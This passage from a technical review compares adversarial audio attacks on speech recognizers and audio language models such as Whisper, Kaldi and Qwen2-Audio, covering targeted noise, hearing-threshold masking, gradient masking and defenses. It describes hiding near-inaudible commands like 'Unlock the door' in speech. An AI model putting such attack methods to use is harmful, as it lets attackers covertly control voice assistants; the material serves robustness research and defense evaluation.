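Attacks on a smaller Transformer trained only on LibriSpeech succeeded in every case, at 37 dB. Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper was somewhat more robust to targeted attacks but still largely vulnerable, and that multilingual training might help. The multilingual models do look harder to attack than the English-only models at each of the four sizes where both versions exist. Across those sizes, attacks succeeded in 47 of 68 attempts on the multilingual models and 60 of 68 on the English-only models, and the multilingual models required louder noise.

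The effect of size is less clear. There were 17 recordings, so each one changes the success rate by about six percentage points. The attack also penalized noise energy four times as heavily for the small, medium and large models as for the tiny and base ones, which could by itself have lowered the larger models' success rates. The mean SNR has problems too. The attack lowered its noise limit at most eight times, which stopped the search at an SNR of about 45 dB, so it might have succeeded against some of the English-only models with even quieter noise. Olivier and Raj say they counted only attacks above 30 dB as successes, but the mean SNRs for the medium and large multilingual models are below 30 dB, so the table cannot have followed this rule throughout.

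Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detector. Unless the user specifies a language, the model detects one and uses it as one of the decoder's starting tokens. Olivier and Raj attacked only this detector, with 30 PGD steps and noise at 45 dB. For Armenian and Lithuanian, the medium model's word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true language and the one the attack had selected. English and Italian, which are much better represented in the training data, were less affected. The attacker can't choose the words this way, but the attack shows how strongly one wrong token at the start can affect everything after it. The same effect may have influenced the targeted results, because noise strong enough to force an English sentence might sometimes change the detected language as well, which would spoil the transcript only in the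 multilingual models. Olivier and Raj did not test this.

### A stronger result in 2026

The failures in the 2022 experiment probably had more to do with the attack than with Whisper. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) attacked Whisper models on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, each with a different target sentence, using 4,000 steps per recording. They repeated the experiment in three number formats, which differ in how coarsely they round calculations. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced the exact target for all 100 recordings in two formats and for 92 in the third. The masking-based attack had the same success rates.

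Pizarro and colleagues then converted the finished recordings from the 32-bit format used for the attack to the standard 16-bit format, a change that barely affects the recognition of normal speech. After the conversion, 72% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks on Whisper no longer produced the exact target, and the target WER rose to 79%. For a CTC model, 28% failed and the target WER was 6%. Dividing the target WER by the share of failures gives a rough estimate of the errors in a typical failed attack, with about a quarter of the target's words wrong for the CTC model and all of them wrong for Whisper.

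The two decoders should behave this way if a tiny change flips one output. A CTC model predicts each output independently, so it can misspell a word and still get the next one right. An autoregressive decoder has to continue from its mistake, and if the first token flips, it may go back to transcribing the original speech. The comparison is only suggestive, since the CTC model also had a different encoder. These failures also don't protect a recognizer if the attacker expects them. In tests on CTC models, Pizarro and colleagues optimized the noise over all three formats together, and the attack again succeeded every time.

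### Language models as decoders

Some newer systems replace the recognizer's decoder with a full language model. Qwen2-Audio joins the encoder of Whisper's large model to a language model with about seven billion parameters, and can answer spoken requests as well as transcribe them. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked it with a teacher-forced loss, using three short commands such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". They tried two durations and two noise limits, the lower of which was 1% of the maximum amplitude. For every combination, all ten sampled outputs matched the target exactly. However, the input contained only the noise, with no speech to override, which makes this an easier task than the attacks on Lingvo and Whisper.

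In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) overrode speech without computing any gradient through the language model. They synthesized a voice speaking the command and saved the encoder's output for it. They then optimized a single perturbation, limited to 2% of the maximum amplitude, to push the encoder's output for any recording towards this reference, frame by frame. They tested three commands on 3,000 recordings each. The success rate ranged from 73% for "Hey Qwen", where they also accepted variant spellings of the name, to 93% for "Unlock the door".

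The attack by Ziv and colleagues avoids the mismatch between teacher forcing and free running. The decoder receives roughly the same input as if somebody had spoken the command, so it transcribes the command as it normally would. A decoder that recognizes speech well therefore helps the attacker. This supports the idea that much of the vulnerability lies in the encoder, at least for short, natural commands.

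Longer targets may be harder to force. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the reply they tried to force from Qwen2-Audio in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, using noise designed to survive audio compression. The attack was reliable up to eight words, weakened between 15 and 20, and had collapsed by 32. They tested only three recordings per length, and the target was an assistant's reply, not a transcript. Qin and colleagues forced 16-word targets on Lingvo, which suggests that writing token by token does not in itself limit an attacker to short commands.

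### No matched CTC model

Neither autoregressive decoding nor training on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech stopped attackers from choosing the transcript. It is unclear whether either made the attack harder, because Qin and colleagues attacked only Lingvo, and Olivier and Raj compared Whisper only with another attention model. The 2026 experiment did include a CTC model, and attacks on Whisper needed less noise relative to the speech than attacks on that model. But its wav2vec 2.0 encoder differed from Whisper's in design and pretraining, so the difference in noise can't be attributed to the decoder.

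## Kaldi: attacking a hybrid system

In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi without needing a gradient through its word-graph search, the step that makes a hybrid system look harder to attack than Lingvo or Whisper because it provides no gradient. The researchers chose a state for every frame in advance, changed the audio until the network gave those states high probabilities, and ran the decoder only to check whether it output the target sentence.

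### How much the word graph protects

The search returns the path with the highest total score. Apart from a constant that scales the acoustic part, the score of a path is

score = Σ [log P(sₜ|x + δ) − log P(sₜ)] + graph weights

where sₜ is the path's state in frame t, P(sₜ|x + δ) is the network's probability for it, and P(sₜ) is its frequency in the training data. Only the first term depends on the noise, so for a fixed path, differentiating through the graph would add nothing to the gradient of frame-level cross-entropy. What the attacker lacks is information about rival paths. The loss keeps pushing on frames where the target already leads, and it doesn't show which other sentence is closest to winning.

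The graph scores ordinary sentences higher than odd ones, but the network's scores can easily outweigh this. Suppose the language model assigns the original sentence a billion times the probability of the target, a difference of 20.7 in natural logarithms. A five-second recording has about 500 frames, so the target path's acoustic score must exceed the original's by an average of 0.04 per frame. Kaldi decoders commonly scale acoustic scores down to about a tenth, which raises the required margin to 0.4. With that margin, the target's state only has to be about 1.5 times as probable as the original's on average, after correcting for how common each state is.

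The search can also help the attacker, because Kaldi still outputs the target when a few frames are wrong, as long as no competing path scores better overall. In a greedy CTC decoder, those frames would put wrong letters into the output. But the search also drops weak paths as it runs, so a target that scores badly at the start can be lost before later frames support it. The lexicon was only a minor restriction for Schönherr and colleagues, because it contained more than 100,000 words.

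### Choosing a state for every frame

For example, an attacker might want a two-second recording to be transcribed as "open the door". The sentence has nine speech sounds, or phones. With three states per phone, the path must go through 27 states in order over about 200 frames. There are more than 10³² ways to divide the frames among the states. All of them produce the same sentence, but the attacker has to pick one.

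The simplest choice gives every state an equal share of the recording, here about seven frames. This ignores the sound of the recording, so a vowel in the target may fall on silence or a hiss. Forced alignment instead finds the path for the target sentence that best fits the original recording. The fit is poor because the speaker isn't saying the target sentence, but the path can place a vowel where the speech already has a similar one. Schönherr and colleagues ran Kaldi's alignment tool before the first gradient step and kept the same path throughout. If the tool found no path, they used equal shares.

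*CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) attacked another Kaldi model by hiding commands in songs. It took the state sequence from a clear recording of the command. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) kept forced alignment and added simulated room echoes, so that the attack also worked through a loudspeaker.

### Feature extraction as network layers

Schönherr and colleagues used four fixed layers to carry the gradient from the acoustic network's input features back to the audio samples. In the table, x(t, n) is sample n of frame t, N is the number of samples per frame, and k is a frequency.

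| Layer | Calculation | Derivative with respect to its input |
|---|---|---|
| Windowing | v(t, n) = w(n) · x(t, n) | w(n) |
| Fourier transform | X(t, k) = Σ v(t, n) · e^(−i2πkn/N) | e^(−i2πkn/N) |
| Squared magnitude | M(t, k) = a² + b², where X = a + ib | 2a for the real part, 2b for the imaginary part |
| Logarithm | χ(t, k) = log M(t, k) | 1/M(t, k) |

The window multiplies each sample by a fixed weight. The Fourier transform is a weighted sum with fixed coefficients, so each coefficient is also the derivative. The squared magnitude discards the phase of the complex number X. It has no single well-defined derivative with respect to X, so Schönherr and colleagues handled the real and imaginary parts separately. Multiplying the four derivatives gives the effect of one sample on one feature:

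∂χ(t, k)/∂x(t, n) = 2 · w(n) · [a · cos(2πkn/N) − b · sin(2πkn/N)] / (a² + b²)

The full gradient for a sample is the sum of these terms over all frequencies and all overlapping frames that contain the sample. Each term also includes the gradient that the acoustic network passes back to the corresponding feature.

Because of the denominator, the features are most sensitive where the recording is quiet. Raising a frequency component's magnitude by 0.1 changes the feature by 0.19 if the magnitude was 1, but by only 0.002 if it was 100. Without a constraint to prevent it, the optimization may therefore put much of its noise into quiet parts of the spectrum, where little speech masks it.

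To counter this, Schönherr and colleagues used hearing thresholds like those in the attack on Lingvo, computed with the hearing model used in MP3 compression. At every step, they multiplied the gradient by two factors between zero and one. The first reaches zero where the noise exceeds the hearing threshold by more than a limit λ, and the second is larger where the threshold is high. With λ set to 20 dB, the attack stops adding noise wherever it is already 20 dB above the estimated threshold. The noise can still exceed this limit because changing one frequency also affects neighboring ones. Their measure of audible noise, φ, is the average excess over the threshold in decibels.

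### Results on the Wall Street Journal recordings

The attacked system followed Kaldi's standard recipe for more than 80 hours of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the first experiments, Schönherr and colleagues used 70 test recordings from ten speakers and 500 gradient steps. With equal shares and no hearing limit, the target WER was 1.43%, but φ was 11.62 dB, so the noise was clearly audible. A hearing limit of 20 dB reduced φ to 7.04 dB and raised the target WER to 64.29%. When they replaced the equal shares with forced alignment, the target WER fell to 36.43% and φ to 5.49 dB.

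The last two figures come from attacks that used the same model, recordings, number of steps and hearing limit, and differed only in the state path. Changing the path removed more than 40% of the word errors and made the noise quieter. If Schönherr and colleagues had tried only equal shares, Kaldi would have seemed much more robust than it is. Even 36.43% probably overstates its robustness, because the attack never updated the path. Forced alignment finds the best path for the original recording, which may no longer be the best one once the noise has changed the audio.

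The path seems to matter mainly when the attacker can add only a little noise. Without a hearing limit, the full attack had a target WER of 2.14%, no better than equal shares. A hearing limit makes it important to reuse sounds that already fit, because the attacker can no longer add unlimited noise to overwrite the others.

The hearing limit itself had an even larger effect, as the results for speech after 500 steps show:

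| Noise allowed above the hearing threshold | Target WER | Audible noise φ |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 50 dB | 6.96% | 6.67 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

More steps made the attack more successful but added more noise. At 30 dB, doubling the number of steps lowered the target WER to 7.50% and raised φ to 6.85 dB.

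The length of the target mattered too. Schönherr and colleagues varied the number of phones they tried to fit into each second of speech and ran 200 attacks at each rate. The target WER was lowest at about 4 phones per second and rose clearly at higher rates. Rates below that made little difference and required longer recordings. Fluent English usually has more than ten phones per second, so the attack worked best with targets much shorter than the original sentence. In one example, a 21-word sentence about the cost of a Disney project became "I am a space invader coming for you".

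The often-quoted success rate of up to 98% comes from an easier test. Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings and targets at random, allowing at most 6 phones per second. They ran the decoder after every 100 steps and stopped at the first exact match or after 5,000 steps. With speech and a limit of 40 dB, 98 of 100 attacks succeeded. The lowest result was 91 of 100, for music at 0 dB, so at least 91% of attacks with speech at 0 dB succeeded. That strict hearing limit had produced a target WER of 138% for speech after 500 steps, so it mostly slowed the attack down.

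Listeners understood the speech in the altered recordings about as well as in the originals. In a test with 22 people, the word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions, and nobody made out a hidden sentence. When listeners could compare the two versions directly, they usually rated the original higher. They also rated altered recordings made with a hearing limit significantly better than those made without one.

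### Later attacks on hybrid systems

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *DOMPTEUR*, reran the attack on an unmodified Kaldi system with 50 recordings and one four-word target. Without a hearing limit, the attack succeeded on at least 49 recordings at each of four step sizes, but the average SNR, computed over short segments, ranged from 5.8 dB to −13.7 dB. With a hearing limit, it succeeded on 16 to 28 recordings, depending on the step size, and on 37 with at least one of the four. The choice of step size alone could therefore make the same model appear much more or less robust.

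Forced alignment followed by PGD became a common way to attack hybrid systems. In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021) used it on a small recognizer for spoken digits. Each target was one to five random digits, and the target WER over 1,000 attacks was 10.46%. The recognizer had only 95 states and a vocabulary of ten digits, so these results provide little evidence of how a large word graph affects an attack.

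In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing the decoder's role. They attacked four versions of a similar digit recognizer, each with a different acoustic network. One network was ordinary, and the other three were designed to average several predictions. The attacks worked best on the ordinary network. On the others, word accuracy measured against the target reached only 40% to 70%, even when the noise limit was so high that raising it further didn't help. All four versions used the same kind of search, so the difference must come from the networks or from how well the attack suited them.

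The attack may indeed have been poorly suited to the averaging networks. In preliminary tests, Däubener and colleagues computed the gradient from several predictions at once, which had strengthened attacks in earlier work on images. On the digit recognizer, this weakened the attacks, and the recognizer more often output the original text. Däubener and colleagues suspect that the cause is the Viterbi search, which favors sequences of states that are consistent over time. The search may therefore resist an attack whose effect varies from frame to frame, but they did not test the same networks with a different decoder.

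A newer hybrid system makes the whole pipeline differentiable. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues attacked such a model, trained with a loss called lattice-free MMI, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022). On 100 LibriSpeech recordings, the target WER after 500 PGD steps was 40.71% with a noise limit of 0.01 and 16.47% with a limit of 0.1, which made the noise very noticeable. When they added slight random noise to the model's input as a defense, the target WER at the 0.01 limit fell to 16.37%, meaning the attack worked better. The undefended model therefore probably seemed robust partly because the attack had not found the best noise.

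### Why Kaldi and Lingvo cannot be ranked

The attack on Lingvo also used a model of hearing, and it never failed. The hybrid system would look far more robust than Lingvo if this result were compared with Kaldi's target WER of 36.43%, but about equally vulnerable if it were compared with the 98% success rate. Qin and colleagues wrote that they could not directly compare their results with those for Kaldi because the systems were too different.

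Qin and colleagues also used up to 5,000 steps, ten times as many as in the experiment that produced the 36.43%. They applied the hearing threshold only after finding noise that worked, while Schönherr and colleagues applied their limit from the first step, which may have made Kaldi look harder to attack. Schönherr and colleagues also used short targets, which made Kaldi look easier to attack, while Qin and colleagues replaced each sentence with one of similar length. The experiments used different recordings too, and nobody has measured how much each of these differences matters.

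The loudness of the noise doesn't show which system is more vulnerable either. Successful attacks on Kaldi had an average SNR of 15.88 dB without a hearing limit and 21.76 dB with a limit of 20 dB. The averages for Whisper were all higher, meaning the noise was quieter relative to the speech, but the attack on Whisper lowered its noise limit after each success, while the attack on Kaldi never searched for the quietest noise that would work. At the strictest hearing limit for Kaldi, 0 dB, the SNR was only 19.38 dB, so the noise had more energy than at 20 dB. Schönherr and colleagues note that every step can add noise, and the strictest limit required more steps.

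## The same attacks run on several models

Attacking one recognizer at a time cannot show which architecture is more vulnerable, so researchers began to run the same attack on several. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compared two models, and *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared seven. Both studies included a recurrent CTC model and a Transformer with an attention decoder. The Transformer seemed harder to attack than the CTC model in the 2021 study, but in the 2022 study an attacker could control it with much quieter noise than the CTC model required.

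### Two models under weak attacks

Żelasko and colleagues compared DeepSpeech 2, which outputs characters, with a Transformer from the Espresso toolkit. They trained both on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech and attacked the first 100 test recordings.

Żelasko and colleagues began with two quick attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every audio sample up or down by the full noise limit. Their version of PGD takes seven steps, each a fifth of the limit. The target for both attacks was a random sentence about as long as the original, but the target WER stayed close to 100%. They therefore report the ordinary WER, which compares the output with what the speaker said. This measures how much an attack disturbs a model, but not whether the attacker can choose the words.

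| Input | DeepSpeech 2 | Transformer | Transformer without label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 10.9% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 20.9% | 11.9% | not tested |
| FGSM, limit 0.001 | 34.6% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| PGD, limit 0.001 | 46.4% | 7.9% | 11.5% |
| FGSM, limit 0.01 | 77.9% | 65.3% | 22.2% |
| PGD, limit 0.01 | 97.5% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
| PGD, limit 0.1 | 111.5% | 97.3% | 108.2% |

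With the perturbation limited to 0.01, or 1% of the largest value a recording can hold, PGD made DeepSpeech 2 useless, but the Transformer still got most words right. FGSM did nearly three times as much damage to the Transformer as PGD. This is suspicious because PGD can correct its direction after every step and should be the stronger attack.

FGSM noise is somewhat louder because it changes every sample by the maximum allowed, but loudness alone does little harm. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has about the same energy as FGSM noise at a limit of 0.01, and it raised the Transformer's WER to only 11.9%. More likely, PGD did worse because the gradients were misleading. Researchers call this gradient masking. A model seems robust because its gradients are little help in finding noise that would fool it, even though such noise exists.

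### Label smoothing

Żelasko and colleagues suspected label smoothing, a training technique in Espresso's standard recipe. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct token towards one. Label smoothing instead uses a target of 1 − α + α/K for the correct token and α/K for each of the others, where K is the number of tokens and α is the smoothing factor. When they retrained the Transformer without smoothing, its WER rose from 22.6% to 58.6% under PGD at a limit of 0.01 and fell from 65.3% to 22.2% under FGSM, so PGD was again the stronger attack.

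Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, work out how the technique changes an image classifier. Let Mᵢ be the lead of the correct class over class i, measured in the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities. The training loss is then

loss = (α/K) Σ Mᵢ + log(1 + Σ e^(−Mᵢ))

Without smoothing, only the second term remains, and the loss keeps falling as the leads grow. With smoothing, the first term penalizes large leads. If all the leads are equal, the loss is lowest when each is log(1 + K(1 − α)/α). For ten classes, that lead is 4.5 at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9.

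An earlier paper, *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019), argues that label smoothing is a real defense because it also shrinks the differences between the gradients of the scores, so a given amount of noise changes the scores less. But the noise an attacker needs is roughly the lead divided by the gradient difference, so if smoothing shrinks both by the same factor, the required noise stays the same. Such shrinking would not mislead PGD either, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

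Fu and colleagues tested the defense against several attacks. With α = 0.9, their smoothed classifier kept 75% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, while an ordinary one dropped to zero. Noise computed on the ordinary model reduced the smoothed model's accuracy to 8%, and a stronger attack that restarted from 20 varied starting points reduced it to 0.15%. A model trained on adversarial images kept 51% accuracy under PGD and 49% under the stronger attack. Fu and colleagues also found that PGD became weaker against the smoothed model when they replaced 10 steps with 20 smaller ones, which resembles the reversal that Żelasko and colleagues saw. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately reproduces the problem by using label smoothing to mask the gradients of an adversarially trained image model, which inflates its measured robustness.

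The image results may not fully apply to speech recognition. Fu and colleagues saw a strong effect only at smoothing factors above 0.3, and Żelasko and colleagues don't report the factor they used. At α = 0.1, a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens would also allow a lead of about 10.7, much larger than ten image classes would allow.

An attacker can use whichever attack works better. At a limit of 0.01, the better attack gave the Transformer a WER of 65.3% with label smoothing and 58.6% without, so the smoothing offered no protection. DeepSpeech 2 reached 97.5%, which makes the gap between the two architectures 32 percentage points, compared with 75 under PGD alone. The Transformer was still harder to disturb, most clearly at a limit of 0.001, where the better attack gave it a WER of 10.2%, compared with 46.4% for DeepSpeech 2.

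### The targeted attack

Żelasko and colleagues tested whether an attacker could choose the transcribed words, using the two-stage attack that Qin and colleagues had developed for Lingvo. They ran it on 100 pairs of recordings and target sentences of similar length. The models had differed greatly under PGD, but their target WERs were similar under this attack, at 5.1% for DeepSpeech 2, 4.0% for the Transformer and 5.8% for the Transformer without label smoothing.

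These figures don't show that the models are equally vulnerable, because Żelasko and colleagues chose different settings for each model to get a low target WER. The noise limit started at 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and at 0.75 for the Transformer. If attacking the Transformer really required a limit 75 times as high, it would be far more robust than DeepSpeech 2.

But the starting limit is a poor guide to the final noise, because the attack lowers the limit after each success and the noise may never have reached 0.75. If each step moves a sample by the learning rate, as in the original attack, the noise would need 750 steps in the same direction to reach its limit on the Transformer, but only 13 on DeepSpeech 2.

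Żelasko and colleagues report no SNR for the finished noise, but its effect on the other model gives some indication of how loud it was. The noise made for the Transformer raised DeepSpeech 2's ordinary WER to 81.2%, while the noise made for DeepSpeech 2 raised the Transformer's to only 17.9%. Neither produced the target sentence on the other model. Żelasko and colleagues attribute the damage to DeepSpeech 2 partly to the loudness of the noise made for the Transformer. But DeepSpeech 2 was also more sensitive to noise of any kind, so the loudness remains uncertain.

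The number of attack steps can matter more than the model. *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, from the defense-testing platform Armory, reports results for the same type of attack on DeepSpeech 2. The WER, apparently measured against the target, was 63% with 100 steps in the first stage, 20% with 200 and 11% with 400. Żelasko and colleagues also allowed 100 steps in the first stage but got 5.1%, so two tests of the same type of attack on the same type of model can differ by almost 60 percentage points.

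### Random noise and a vocoder as defenses

Żelasko and colleagues then tried two defenses on both models. The first, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to every recording before recognition. They also retrained the models on noisy recordings to make them more robust to this noise. The second is a vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from a compressed description of the sound. Their vocoder, WaveGAN, received only the log-mel spectrogram, and they hoped the reconstruction would remove the adversarial noise.

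| Defense | DeepSpeech 2: clean WER | DeepSpeech 2: target WER | Transformer: clean WER | Transformer: target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Random noise before recognition | 20.9% | 80.1% | 11.9% | 24.7% |
| Random noise in training | 13.2% | 82.6% | 5.6% | 12.6% |
| Random noise in both | 14.7% | 86.7% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Vocoder | 14.1% | 101.8% | 5.3% | 100.1% |
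| Vocoder and noise in training | 17.0% | 102.4% | 5.2% | 101.7% |
| The same, with the attacker optimizing through the vocoder | 17.5% | 93.0% | not tested | not tested |

The attacks' starting limits offer a simpler explanation than architecture for why random noise seems to protect DeepSpeech 2 much better than the Transformer. On DeepSpeech 2, no sample of the attack's first-stage noise could exceed 0.01. The defense's random noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, so it had at least as much energy as the first-stage attack. On the Transformer, the attacker could use much louder noise against the same defense.

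Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, object that these tests used no adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. When a model adds new random noise on every run, each gradient depends on one draw of that noise. Their attack, a version of the Carlini-Wagner method without a strict limit on the size of the perturbation, averages the gradients from 16 draws at every step.

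With this attack, the undefended DeepSpeech 2 had a target WER of 0% at an SNR of 27 dB. After training with random noise, the target WER was still 0%, but the attack needed louder noise, at an SNR of 19 dB or 15 dB depending on how loud the training noise was. When the model also added noise before recognition, the target WER was 11% at 14 dB and 9% at 8 dB. The targets were easier than those of Żelasko and colleagues, since Olivier and Raj used only three fixed sentences and chose the one closest in length to the original. Even so, the attack succeeded completely on a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 that looked almost immune under a limit of 0.01, when it could use noise 8 to 12 dB louder than on the undefended model. Olivier and Raj did not run the targeted attack on a Transformer because they knew of no available code for it.

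The vocoder blocked the target sentence on both models as long as the attacker did not account for the vocoder. It also recovered part of the original speech. Under the targeted attack, the ordinary WER fell from above 100% to 48.0% for DeepSpeech 2 and 37.4% for the Transformer. Adding noise in training lowered it further, to 37.2% and 15.8% respectively.

Żelasko and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on the vocoder only with DeepSpeech 2, because the Transformer was much larger and would have needed too much computation. The noise now passed through the vocoder well enough to raise the ordinary WER from 37.2% to 97.6%. The target WER stayed high, at 93.0%, and they concluded that the vocoder could apparently still keep the attacker from choosing the words. The evidence for this is weak, because the attack could hardly control this version of DeepSpeech 2 in the first place. The model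 had also been trained on noisy recordings, and such a model had a target WER of 82.6% even without a vocoder.

### Seven models under the Carlini-Wagner attack

Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison used ready-made models from SpeechBrain, an open-source toolkit. Two were attention encoder-decoders of the LAS type, one built from Transformer layers and the other from LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network. Both were joint CTC/attention models, so Olivier and Raj could remove the attention decoder and treat the encoder with its CTC output as a separate model. The remaining three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, whose encoder first learns from unlabelled speech.

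The Carlini-Wagner attack ran on all seven models with the same settings. It used 100 LibriSpeech recordings and up to 5,000 steps, and the target was whichever of three sentences matched best in length. None of the models used an external language model.

| Model | Clean WER | Success rate | Target WER | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention | 5.02% | 66% | 16.98% | 14 dB |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.15% | 91% | 4.63% | 23 dB |
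| Transformer, attention | 4.11% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.88% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 6.27% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 2.85% | 100% | 0% | 32 dB |

The attention output was harder to attack than the CTC output, by 9 dB with the LSTM encoder and 3 dB with the Transformer. The encoder made a larger difference. The attack needed noise 17 dB louder on the LSTM than on the Transformer with the CTC output, and 23 dB louder with the attention output. The 14 dB average for the LSTM attention model would be higher than the noise level the attack needed if it includes failed attempts, because the attack lowers its noise limit only after it succeeds.

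Recognition accuracy does not predict how the models rank under attack. The LSTM attention model and the Transformer attention model differ by less than one percentage point on clean speech but by 23 dB under attack.

### PGD reverses the ranking

Olivier and Raj also ran an untargeted PGD attack with 100 steps on the full clean test set. Under this attack, the Transformers had lower error rates than the LSTMs at equal noise levels, which made them look more robust. Żelasko and colleagues had seen the same pattern when comparing their Transformer with DeepSpeech 2. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, the LSTMs looked more robust.

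The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because only the Carlini-Wagner attack was targeted. A Transformer might recognize speech well enough to keep most words correct under an untargeted attack, yet still produce an attacker's chosen text when the attacker tunes the noise for thousands of steps. The attacks also differed in length, with 100 steps for the untargeted attack and 5,000 for Carlini-Wagner. Finding out which difference matters would require running targeted PGD, or a much longer untargeted attack, on the same models.

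Olivier and Raj call the reversal hard to explain, but they suggest why the attention models resisted both attacks better than the CTC models. An attention decoder adds layers for the gradient to pass through, and greater depth can cause gradient masking. They see support for this in the results for the Transformer attention model. It resisted PGD better than its CTC counterpart, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which works well even when gradients are difficult, succeeded against it every time.

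Two of their other experiments help test the idea. One used a genetic attack, which starts with a set of candidate noises and repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging ones. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot weaken it. At an average SNR of 20 dB, it raised the ordinary WER to 25.5% for the LSTM attention model and 24.3% for the LSTM CTC model. The Transformers reached 21.6% with attention and 20.6% with CTC. The attention models no longer had an advantage, as expected if gradient masking had caused it. But the differences between attention and CTC are only about one percentage point, and the attack was weak and untargeted.

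In the other experiment, Olivier and Raj computed PGD noise on the LSTM CTC model and tested it on the LSTM attention model, which has the same encoder. At an SNR of 25 dB, the attention model's ordinary WER was 121%. Noise that disrupts the shared encoder evidently also disrupts the attention decoder, even though the noise was computed without gradients from that decoder.

Targeted noise, by contrast, transferred poorly. When Olivier and Raj transferred the Carlini-Wagner noise in the same way, the target WER was 86%, compared with less than 5% on the CTC model itself. The attacker apparently had to fit the noise to the particular output to choose the words, so the transfer experiment can't show whether the attention output makes targeted attacks harder.

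Gradient masking could also explain why the attack failed on 34 recordings with the LSTM attention model. The attack never failed on Lingvo, another recurrent attention model, so these models are not immune as a class. Olivier and Raj kept each attack's settings constant across models, which can skew the comparison because the same settings may suit some models better than others. On Kaldi, for example, changing the step size alone greatly affected the number of successes. Trying a few different step sizes or several random starting points would show whether the 66% success rate reflects the model or the attack.

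The low SNR of the LSTM models is less likely to be due to one particular setting. In the 2021 experiment by Olivier and Raj, the attack on DeepSpeech 2, which also has a recurrent encoder and a CTC output, needed an SNR of 27 dB, close to the LSTM CTC model's 23 dB and far from the Transformer's 40 dB. Recurrent layers could make the attack's optimization harder, because the gradient passes through many time steps, or they could make the models themselves harder to fool. Either would lower the SNR, so these measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations.

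### Training with and without noise

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) asked whether training on noisy speech also protects against targeted attacks. They trained four SpeechBrain architectures in three ways: on clean speech, on speech at slightly varied speeds, and on speech with varied speeds, background noise and echoes. They used 100 hours of LibriSpeech for training, although some parts of the models had been pretrained on more data.

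The four architectures were a wav2vec 2.0 model with CTC, a Transformer, and two recurrent attention models. One recurrent model had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and a Transformer language model, while the other had 1,000 tokens and a recurrent language model. Pizzi and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack 300 times on every trained model, with up to 3,000 steps. In the table, "clean" means trained on clean speech and "noisy" means trained with all the distortions. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the attack first produced the target.

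| Architecture | Success rate: clean | Success rate: noisy | Relative peak level: clean | Relative peak level: noisy | First success: clean | First success: noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent attention, 5,000 tokens | 88.3% | 74.0% | −27.2 dB | −23.9 dB | 454 | 479 |
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC | 100% | 100% | −35.4 dB | −35.4 dB | 155 | 158 |
| Recurrent attention, 1,000 tokens | 98.3% | 96.0% | −42.0 dB | −37.7 dB | 107 | 186 |
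| Transformer | 100% | 100% | −56.3 dB | −54.9 dB | 19 | 20 |

The ranking by Pizzi and colleagues partly agrees with Olivier and Raj's. The Transformer was again the easiest to attack, a recurrent attention model was the hardest, and wav2vec 2.0 was in between. Pizzi and colleagues used the same toolkit as Olivier and Raj and the attack code they had released, so the agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does show that the result held with different training data and three times as many recordings.

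The recurrent model with 1,000 tokens does not fit the pattern. It has nearly the same design as the one with 5,000 tokens and similar accuracy on clean speech, yet the attack worked on it with noise almost 15 dB quieter. By relative peak level, it was easier to attack than wav2vec 2.0. Vocabulary size can't fully explain the difference, because the Transformer also had 5,000 tokens and was the easiest to attack. The language models and training runs also differed. If two recurrent attention models can differ by 15 dB, a similar gap between an attention model and a CTC model is poor evidence that the type of output affects vulnerability.

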